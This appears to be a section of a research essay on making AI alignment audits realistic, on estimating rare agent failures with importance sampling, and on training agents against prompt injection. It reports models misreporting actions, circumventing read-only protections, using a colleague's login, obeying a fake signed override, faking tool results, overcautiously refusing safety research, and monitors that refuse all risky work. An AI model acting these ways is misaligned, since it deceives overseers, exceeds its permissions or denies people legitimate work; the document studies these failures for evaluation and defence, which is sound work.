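3. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks whichever version looks more like real use. Each draft goes through two rounds of this.
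4. The four surviving versions compete in pairs, again with the copy as judge, and the winner goes to the target.

They ran 149 scenarios on four targets, with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor throughout. The last column shows the change in Petri's "concerning" score, a general measure of misaligned behavior.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, refined audits | Concerning behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
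| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The target model both guides the revisions and judges the win rate, so the gains show that it rates the audits as more realistic, not necessarily that the tool results are more accurate.

Refinement also pulled audits away from their purpose. A judge rated how well the audits followed the scenario on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for audits of GPT-5.5, and by less for the other targets. To find the cause, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, using ten scenarios where the rating had fallen sharply. The audits kept to their purpose only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the specific aim of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. In the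 database case, a critic that overlooks the aim might point out that most cleanups go smoothly, and the auditor might then write a cleanup in which nothing can go wrong.

The audits' drift from their instructions doesn't explain the gain in realism, however, because win rates still rose in the scenarios where the audits stayed close to them.

To test whether more searching would have been a better use of the extra computation, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave an ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30, roughly matching the computation used for refinement. The auditor could go back and try different approaches, and it typically produced five to nine branches per audit. For all three targets in this comparison, the worst branch was more concerning than the refined audit but much less realistic. The most realistic branch had a win rate of only 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for refinement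 on the same comparison set. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the most realistic branch was hardly more realistic than an ordinary audit.

More searching appeared to find worse behavior partly because later branches tended to drift away from the scenario. When Ahlqvist and colleagues excluded branches that had drifted, the worst remaining branch for Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36 out of 1 for concerning behavior. The refined audit scored about the same, 0.35, with a single run that was more realistic than those branches.

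### From drastic actions to quiet compliance

The kind of failure also changed, which the overall scores don't show. The table shows the number of audits, out of nearly 150 per model, in which the judges scored a behavior at least 5 out of 10.

| Behavior | Model | Ordinary audits | Refined audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drastic initiatives that nobody asked for | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 5 |
| Going along with harm that looks legitimate | Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 19 |
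| Going along with harm that looks legitimate | Opus 4.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreporting during long tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 17 |
| Misreporting during long tasks | Opus 4.8 | 5 | 14 |

In one scenario, the model monitors emissions at a power station and can send alerts to the regulator. In the ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 found evidence that the plant was hiding illegal emissions and immediately alerted the regulator. It refused the superintendent's order to cancel the alert, then stood down when a regional director told it to. When it learned that the plant would file a false report within the hour, it sent a second alert. In the refined audit, emissions stayed within the permit, nobody gave GPT-5.5 an order, and the plant manager was reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the rest to management.

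Realism had the opposite effect in a scenario about a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary audit made it explicit what the market sold and began with a bare request for MDMA, which every target refused. The refined version read like normal online retail, and the customer wanted sellers with good reviews. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused, but Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers before stopping a turn later.

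The same thing happened in office work. After a partner at a law firm dismissed Sonnet 4.6's objection, the model drafted entries for a court document on grounds it had called legally unsound in its own memo. A test that states the harmful purpose at the start would miss these failures, because the model can simply refuse.

GPT-5.5 refused four times when a supervisor bluntly told it to approve videos that broke the rules, but in the refined version it approved the content after receiving an official-looking signed override.

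Part of the change comes from the audits being longer. The share of Opus 4.8's audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46%, and a model has more to misreport in a longer task. In one audit, Opus 4.8 told a director that it had sent a compliance notice to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. To separate the effect of length from that of realism, a tester would need to compare these audits with ordinary ones of the same length, and Ahlqvist and colleagues don't report that comparison for these behaviors.

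### Realistic settings and realistic situations

A test can place an unlikely situation in convincing software. Kissane and colleagues found this with a scenario in which the target learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with real prompts and codebases, the scenario's win rate against a mix of real transcripts was near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and codebases to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

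More convincing user messages did not solve the problem either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a tool that writes messages in the style of real ChatGPT users. In tests of sycophancy, it raised the win rate of the user's first message from 23% to 47%, but whole audits looked no more realistic. The judge cited unnatural user behavior in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it still cited harmful subjects and conversations that developed too neatly. When it mistook real conversations for tests, it also often cited harmful subjects but seldom a neat story. An auditor could therefore gain more by planning messier conversations than by polishing single messages.

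For coding agents, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the target inside its usual harness, the software that surrounds the model, such as Claude Code for Claude models. The harness supplies the real system prompt, tool definitions and reminders, but the auditor still invents the tool results. The method, DISH, raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were at most two percentage points and not significant. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

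Concerning behavior changed less consistently with the harness. It rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most of these scenarios had high stakes, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere. To remove this sign of a test, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor re-create 50 ordinary coding sessions from their first messages. Neither method alone brought the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, so the simulated tool results and users were still recognizable when the task was real.

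The UK AI Security Institute had more success making ordinary tasks realistic, though it tested older models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes test software that imitates Claude Code's system prompt and tools. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models still recognized the institute's sabotage scenarios, in which the model assists with safety research at an AI company and could quietly do the work badly.

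The institute found no sabotage by any of its four models. A model judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and rejected them all. The tests did find that Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice to help staff with their own work, once with a simple formatting task. Two incidents are weak evidence of how often refusals happen, but they confirm that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation.

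Testers can also write a blueprint in advance that fixes the agent's files, system prompt and tools and describes how the simulated user behaves. Researchers compared audits with and without blueprints in 16 code-sabotage scenarios, running 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in total. Neither version produced clear sabotage. In the flagged audits without blueprints, the auditor had often nudged the model toward sabotage, while those with blueprints more often reflected the model's own choices, some of which were arguably unauthorized. The blueprints also kept the simulated files nearly the same across repeats, which makes it easier to tell whether the agent or the simulated world caused a different outcome.

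### Realistic tests that still find failures

A realistic test can still produce a high failure rate. Lim and Neo continued real coding sessions with a few simulated exchanges and tested three models in three situations. The realism win rate was nearly the same across the situations, but the failure rates differed.

| Situation | Behavior that counted as a failure | Failures per 100 audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
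| The agent's own login fails while a colleague's is available | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files anyway | 6 to 31 |
| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87 to 94 |

Even the highest rate is hard to interpret, because an agent could reasonably take a read-only file for a mistake in the settings. Lim and Neo reran the test with an explicit rule against editing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped editing them entirely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. Most of the original failures therefore came from ambiguity about whether the agent could edit the file, which a more realistic test would not have revealed. For the database cleanup, this suggests running the test both with and without an instruction to keep the invoices.

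### The same trade-off in driving simulators

Researchers who generate dangerous traffic scenes have measured this trade-off more directly, because they can vary the steering strength and keep everything else fixed. In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) tested three strengths on 100 scenes. The last column measures how far the simulated acceleration and jerkiness differ from those of real traffic, so lower is better.

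| Steering | Collisions with the tested car | Attackers that left the road | Difference from real driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 |
| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 |

Stronger steering made the scenes less realistic, but it may still have produced more usable crashes. If the collision and off-road percentages count the same attacking cars, and every attacker that left the road also hit the tested car, then collisions in which the attacker stayed on the road still rose from 16.1% to 42.0%. The true gain is probably smaller, because staying on the road is only a minimal test of realism. Even so, a tester who can reliably filter out unrealistic scenes might prefer the stronger setting.

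Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, argue that different uses need different settings. A stress test may call for extreme behavior, while training a driving program on behavior that is too extreme can make it overly cautious. They train two versions of a traffic model, one favoring danger and the other realism, and blend their parameters:

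θ(λ) = (1 − λ) × θ_real + λ × θ_adv

θ stands for a model's parameters and λ ranges from 0 to 1. A tester can change λ to choose a new balance without retraining the model. Some limits don't depend on λ. During training, any path that stays on the road and obeys the map ranks above any path that doesn't, however dangerous the latter is. Nie and colleagues introduced this rule because driving through a building is impossible, and a penalty would only make it undesirable.

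*FREA* (2024) limits the danger itself to prevent unavoidable crashes. Other cars may threaten the tested car only while a safe way out remains.

An agent emulator could combine these ideas. The tester would keep the tool's real rules fixed, guarantee at least one safe course of action, and vary only the pressure. Plotting failures against realism at each level of pressure would give the kind of curve that ASTPrompter presents for text. Critique refinement can't produce that curve because it often changed pressure and realism together.

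### False alarms or missing cases?

When a more realistic test finds fewer failures, the total alone can't show why. For a failure that needs a particular trigger,

failure rate = (share of runs with the trigger) × (failure rate when the trigger is present)

In the database case, suppose the trigger is a failed backup combined with a user in a hurry. The invented figures below show two realistic tests that have the same total but support opposite conclusions.

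| 100 runs of each test | Runs with the trigger | Harmful deletes | Failure rate with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude test | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Realistic test A | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Realistic test B | 8 | 4 | 50% |

Making test A more realistic removed false alarms. The agent faced the same dangerous situations as often as before and nearly always handled them well. In test B, the agent was still as dangerous as before, but the more realistic version seldom placed it in situations where it could fail dangerously.

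GPT-5.5's results look more like test B. Ahlqvist and colleagues read the audits in which its concerning behavior fell most. In most of them, the refined scenario was milder and offered an approved way to raise the problem. A few never reached the test, and GPT-5.5 showed real restraint under similar temptation in only a few. The missing trigger was realistic enough to include in a refined audit. In Sonnet 4.6's refined version of the power station scenario, which nobody tested on GPT-5.5, emissions crossed the limit, no manager could be reached, and the operator on duty asked for help. Sonnet 4.6 then notified the regulator.

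Refinement may also remove severe cases. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tends to mistake real conversations for tests when they involve harm. A critic with this bias will push the auditor toward harmless situations, even though harmful ones occur in real use. The bias was weaker in Gemini 3 Pro, so a critic from another developer might keep more severe cases, though it would be worse at predicting which situations the target would take for tests.

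The nudged audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also support the false-alarm reading. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite similar evidence from Gram, an auditing system for Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. Because the realism and the nudging both changed, that result doesn't show how much realism contributed. But a failure that depends on the auditor's encouragement is poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

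Neither interpretation explains the results for the Claude models, whose refined audits revealed more failures. These models had looked safer than they were in the crude test because it made the harm obvious.

Testers could often answer the question by reporting how many runs contained the trigger. Lim and Neo noticed that in some of their audits, the agent never came across the colleague's login. If only 20 of 100 agents had seen the login and 4 had used it, the failure rate would be 4% overall but 20% among the agents that saw it.

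It would also help to stop the critic from changing the facts the test depends on. In the database case, a program could hold the failed backup and the user's deadline constant, and the critic could change only the wording and surrounding detail. A tester could then search widely with crude scenarios, which takes little effort, and rerun those that produced the most serious failures in a refined version with the same trigger. If the agent checks the backup in the refined version, the original failure probably depended on the crude presentation. If it deletes the records again, the tester has a more realistic example of the same failure.

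## How likely is a failure that was found, and how much should it count?

Even a realistic failure is only one example, and the percentage of steered runs that fail doesn't show how often the failure would occur in use. OpenAI has measured something close to both rates for GPT-5.4, and no single factor converts one into the other. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time on hard prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. In ordinary ChatGPT use, it did so in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies, about 1,200 times less often. For hateful content, the rates were 5.7% and 39 per 100,000, a factor of about 150. For help with non-violent crime, the hard prompts produced no failures, while ordinary use produced 11.4 per 100,000.

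A tester who controls the simulator can do better if they know how much more often it produces each disturbance than the real world does.

### Correcting for the steering

Let p(x) be the real probability of a sequence of disturbances x, and let f(x) be 1 if the sequence ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the sum over all sequences:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Now suppose the simulator draws its disturbances from a steered distribution, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

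P(failure) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

This is an average over steered runs, so the tester adds up p(x)/q(x) for the failed runs and divides by the total number of steered runs, including those that didn't fail. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average as long as every failure that can really happen has a nonzero probability under q.

In the database cleanup, suppose the tester raises the probability of all three disturbances to 1 in 2.

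| Disturbance | Real probability, p | Steered probability, q | p/q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The delete cascades to invoices | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 0.1 |
| The last backup failed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | 0.04 |
| Nobody notices in time | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 0.4 |
| All three together | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8 | 0.0016 |

The company now loses its invoices in 12.5% of runs, or about 125 in 1,000. Each loss has a weight of 0.0016, so the estimate is 125 × 0.0016 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate of 1 in 5,000. The number of losses has a standard deviation of about 10, so the estimate has a relative error of about 8%. Plain sampling at the real rates would need about 714,000 runs to be as precise.

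Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts. For N runs,

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of steered runs that fail and D measures how unevenly the steering treats different failures. In the database case r is 1/8 and D is zero, because every loss has the same weight, so the error is √(7/1,000), or 8.4%. Stronger steering shrinks the first term. But if it does so by producing one kind of failure over and over while neglecting others, D grows and the estimate can get worse.

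### Errors that more runs don't fix

The 8% covers only chance variation between runs, not mistakes in p, which change the estimate by the same factor. If backups really fail 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 50, each loss should have a weight of 0.008, and the same 125 losses give an estimate of 1 in 1,000. If a delete that cascades always destroys the backup too, much as the delete at PocketOS reportedly did, the weight is 0.08 and the estimate is 1 in 100. The tester would report an error of 8% in all three cases, although the estimates differ by up to a factor of 50.

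The tester can recalculate the weights without rerunning anything, so reporting the estimate for a range of backup failure rates takes almost no extra work. When nobody has measured the rate, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure.

A route to failure that the steered runs never take is harder to deal with. Suppose a nightly job removes any invoice that no longer belongs to a customer, causing permanent loss in 1 cleanup in 2,500. This raises the true failure probability to 3 in 5,000. If the simulator leaves out the nightly job, the estimate stays at 1 in 5,000, and its calculated error is still 8%.

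The result is hardly better if the simulator includes the job but produces this kind of loss in only 1 run in 10,000. About 90% of 1,000-run tests won't contain such a loss, and the tester will again report 1 in 5,000. A single such loss, with its weight of 4, raises the estimate to about 1 in 240. The estimates from many such tests average to the correct rate, but nearly every one is wrong by at least a factor of three.

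Yang and colleagues point out that testers can't detect this problem from the observed weights, because the failures with the largest weights are the ones that steered runs rarely contain. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) gives an example, estimating how often random pushes would tip over a pendulum that a controller was trying to balance. The pendulum could fall left or right, but one of the older methods tested learned to push in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, and they varied so little over ten trials that a tester could easily have thought them reliable.

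### Learning where to steer

Usually a search has to learn which disturbances matter, and it has to do so without fixating on the first failure it finds.

Bayesian safety validation, the method that Moss and colleagues developed, tests the system at a few points and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts whether untested points will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. In every round, the search then tests three new points:

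- one where the prediction is most uncertain
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one from the region where the model predicts failure, with likelier conditions more likely to come up.

The search favors likely conditions at first and gradually widens. At the end, it applies the fitted model to a fine grid of conditions and weights each predicted failure by how likely its conditions are in operation.

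Moss and colleagues used the method on a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network failed to find the runway in 571 of 999 tests (57.2%), but the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about 6 failures in as many tests. They had no true value to compare the estimate with, and they stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches, which recorded flight data would make more realistic.

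They did know the true value in an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. They used this problem to evaluate each part of the search, running 90 tests at a time.

| What the search did | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested uncertain points only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Tested points near the boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Tested predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
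| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The version that found the most failures gave an estimate six times less accurate than the full method's. Exploration alone found few failures, but its estimate was almost as good as the full method's. A team that judges its red-teaming tool by its success rate could therefore end up with one that measures risk poorly.

This method chooses all the conditions before a run starts, and Moss and colleagues tested it with only two variables. Agents act in many steps, and the best disturbance depends on what has already happened. There is little point in making a restore fail if the delete never cascaded. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, derive the ideal way to steer one step at a time. If v(s) is the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure, the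 search should draw each disturbance x with probability

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that x leads to. Each disturbance becomes more likely in proportion to how much it raises the chance of failure.

In the database case with only the original route to loss, v is 1 in 5,000 at the start and 1 in 250 once the delete has cascaded. The formula multiplies the cascade's probability of 1 in 20 by 20, which makes it certain. It also makes the failed backup and the failure to notice certain. Every run then ends in permanent loss with a weight of exactly 1 in 5,000, so a single run would give the right answer. With several routes to failure, the formula would produce each one in its correct proportion. However, it requires v at the start, which is the probability the tester wants to know.

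In practice the search has to use an estimate of v. Corso and colleagues calculated one by working backward from collisions between a self-driving car and one other car. For a junction with four other cars, they solved each pair separately and trained a neural network to combine the solutions. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of choosing disturbances at that junction.

| How the simulator chose disturbances | Runs that ended in a collision | Average log likelihood of the disturbances |
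| --- | --- | --- |
| At their assumed real rates | 0.11% | −0.4 |
| All equally likely | 3.3% | −7.4 |
| Steered by the estimate of v | 22.2% | −0.9 |

Making every disturbance equally likely produced 30 times as many collisions as the assumed real rates, but those collisions depended on very improbable behavior. Using the estimate of v produced almost seven times as many again, and these involved much more ordinary driving. An emulator prompt that only asks for bad outcomes is probably closer to the middle row. Corso and colleagues had no driving data, so they chose the disturbance rates themselves, and they left estimating the failure probability to future work.

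Delecki and colleagues took that next step by training a neural network to choose a distribution of disturbances for each state. They multiplied the ratio p/q from every step to get the weight of a run. They tested the method on the pendulum, a car at a crosswalk, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, and an F-16 avoiding the ground. The true failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per estimate, their method was off by 6% to 18% on average, compared with 28% to 81% for plain sampling. The smallest of these errors are not very meaningful, because the reference value for the pendulum itself has an error of about 7%. It came from 10 million plain runs, which would have contained only about 200 falls.

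### When the agent's own choices vary

The example so far assumes that the agent always deletes the duplicates and only its environment varies. But a language model given the same tool results may delete the records in one run and export them first in another. If the agent permanently deletes the records without exporting them first in only 1 cleanup in 10, the probability of loss per cleanup falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. A tester who steers both the agent and the environment has to correct the estimated probability for both.

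*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to a model's replies. The method creates an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations, samples from the copy, and weights each harmful reply by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. To avoid missing replies that the original model would give, it can blend the two models' probabilities at every token or switch back to the original model partway through. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

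It also found that the result for one prompt is a poor predictor of the results for similar prompts. Phi-4, a small open model, had an estimated probability of about 1 in a million of answering a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the question, the highest probability was 19%. A tester who finds a failure with one wording of the cleanup request would need to estimate its rate over the many ways real users phrase such requests.

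Yang and colleagues went further by training the model's weights to produce the rare event, which works even before anyone has seen an example of it. For a typical event rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from the trained copy of GPT-2 gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true value 95% of the time. That is a rough estimate, but the same number of samples from the original model would almost certainly have missed the event. The events tested, such as certain tokens appearing in a short text, were much simpler than an agent's mistakes, and the largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the sampling effort toward partial replies that look more likely to end in the rare event.

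Long rollouts are difficult for any method that multiplies ratios. If the original and steered models' probabilities differ by 10% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token reply differs from 1 by a factor of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. A single reply can then dominate the estimate. This is another reason to steer an emulator's choice among a few events, such as whether the backup failed, rather than its wording. With three such events, the weight contains three ratios instead of thousands, although the tester still needs real probabilities for those events.

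### Measuring the rate from ordinary use

A developer with enough users can avoid weights by starting from those users' real requests. Williams and colleagues did this to predict misbehavior in new ChatGPT models, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They sampled user messages uniformly, so the candidate model faced the same mix of requests as its predecessor, and they applied the same graders before and after each release.

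The table shows six of the predictions for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model's real rate | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts the model believes are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
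| Calculator hacking (faked web searches) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that misstated tool results would triple, but got the direction wrong for the last two rows. Williams and colleagues made the final predictions after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the data they used to check them.

They compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses hard prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard prompts predicted 7. For example, GPT-5.1 helped with violent crime more than twice as often as GPT-5 on the hard prompts (4.1% against 1.8%), but less often in real use (19.7 against 35.2 per 100,000). Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremist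 content, where every model scored 0%. Hard prompts show whether a new model still fails where earlier ones did, but a model can improve on them while getting worse elsewhere.

A baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was harder to beat. The simulation was closer to the observed rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. It was more useful where behavior changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

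Tool results are the main obstacle to using this method for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of files and services at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator for about 120,000 coding sessions, and their judge could hardly tell its best version from the real tools. Because the simulator had access to the original session, it could also reproduce temporary service failures, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. But the original session becomes less useful once the new model takes a different path.

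Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that simulating ordinary conversations can miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, which would combine this method with importance sampling. They also tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, which testers without access to a company's logs could use. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is close enough to tell common failures from rare ones in chat, but they did not test whether public data would work for agents.

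### Weighing severity by probability

Suppose a safety monitor has to decide whether to allow the database cleanup, and steered emulation has shown how the company could lose its invoices. A reasonable starting point is to weigh this failure by its expected cost, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Say the cleanup is worth $200 to the company and losing the invoices would cost $250,000. Exporting the invoices beforehand costs $5 and fails to protect them 1 time in 100.

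| Decision | Judged by the worst outcome | Expected value if loss has a probability of 1 in 5,000 | Expected value if it is 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | −$249,800 | +$150 | −$2,300 |
| Export, then delete | −$249,805 | +$194.50 | +$170 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A monitor that judged actions only by their worst outcome would refuse both versions of the cleanup. It would rate the careful version slightly worse than the careless one, since a steered emulator can make the export fail too. It would probably refuse most other useful work as well, because almost any change to a database could go badly wrong. Refusing looks perfectly safe in the worst-outcome column only because nobody has searched for bad outcomes of doing nothing, and an emulator steered to find them could destroy the data center anyway.

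A monitor that treated the steered failure rate as the real one would make a similar mistake. Using 12.5%, it would estimate the expected loss from deleting at $31,250, when it is actually $50.

Deleting without an export breaks even at a loss probability of $200/$250,000, or 1 in 1,250. The estimate of 1 in 5,000 is below that, but only by a factor of four, and the backup failure rate alone could be off by that much. The export is worth its $5 whenever the probability of loss is above about 1 in 50,000, a tenth of the estimate, so the monitor can recommend it without knowing the probability precisely. Often the best use of a found failure is to identify a cheap precaution that makes sense over a wide range of probabilities.

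If the three faults are independent, checking the backup before deleting would be about as good as making a separate export. If the delete also destroys the backup, the backup could pass the check and still be lost, but a separate export would protect the invoices.

There are good reasons not to rely on expected cost alone. If losing the invoices would bankrupt the company, a good average over many cleanups doesn't help, because the company wouldn't survive to benefit from the rest. Some harms also fall on people who gain nothing from the action and never agreed to the risk. And when a failure has no reliable probability, the calculation can look more precise than it is. A sensible monitor would use the high end of the plausible probability range for severe, irreversible harms and the central estimate for harms that someone can easily repair. It would still need some probability estimate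 to judge that the failed backup is more likely than three simultaneous fires.

### Training on steered environments

The same problem arises when steered runs supply the reward for training. Losses occur in 12.5% of steered cleanup runs, so an agent that deletes earns $200 − 0.125 × $250,000 = −$31,050 on average. Training on that reward would teach it to refuse. Weighting each run by p/q restores the true average of +$150, because a loss then counts as 0.0016 of a run and a run where nothing goes wrong counts as about 6. The agent would still encounter many losses to learn from. If an export is available, it could learn that exporting before deleting is even better.

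Mou and colleagues trained agents against the planted instructions in their ToolHazard environments, without such weights. They first fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on successful runs without attacks, then applied reinforcement learning in attacked environments with the reward

R = (success at the user's task) − (success of the attacker's task)

The table shows the results on ToolHazard's own test environments, which were separate from the training ones, and on AgentDojo, an independent test of the same kind of attack.

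| Model and test | Attack success, before → after | User's task completed, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, ToolHazard | 25.1% → 22.8% | 38.2% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolHazard | 36.1% → 18.1% | 67.6% → 75.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | 14.2% → 7.2% | 30.0% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo | 29.2% → 18.3% | 43.1% → 52.1% |

Both models became safer and more useful. Much of the gain in usefulness came from the fine-tuning on successful runs, which taught the models to use tools better. That step did little for security on AgentDojo, where it cut attack success against the larger model only to 27.8%. On ToolHazard, it raised attack success against the smaller model to 29.9%. The reinforcement learning in attacked environments therefore seems to have mattered for security.

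Mou and colleagues report no sign that the agents became too ready to refuse. They attribute this to the reward, under which an agent scores 0 for doing nothing and gets the full point only if it finishes the task without obeying the attacker. But this protection depends on how strong the attacks are. Before training, the larger model completed 67.6% of tasks on average, and attacks succeeded against it 36.1% of the time, so its average reward for acting was about 0.32, well above the 0 for doing nothing. Under one of the attacks, GPT-4.1 completed only 41.3% of tasks, down from 78.6% without any attack, and the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time. GPT-4.1 would have averaged about −0.17 under this reward, so training against that attack alone could initially have pushed it toward doing nothing.

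Planted instructions are also an easy case for preserving usefulness, because the agent can ignore them and still finish the user's task. In the database cleanup, the user asked for the dangerous step, so an agent can always avoid the loss by leaving the job undone. Bonagiri and colleagues saw Claude 4 Sonnet quit often, which hints at how strong this tendency can be. The quitting came from an added instruction rather than training, but training on rewards from the same kind of steered emulator would favor the same behavior. To check for it, a developer could give the trained agent cleanups in which the backup is sound and the delete doesn't cascade, and count how many it completes.
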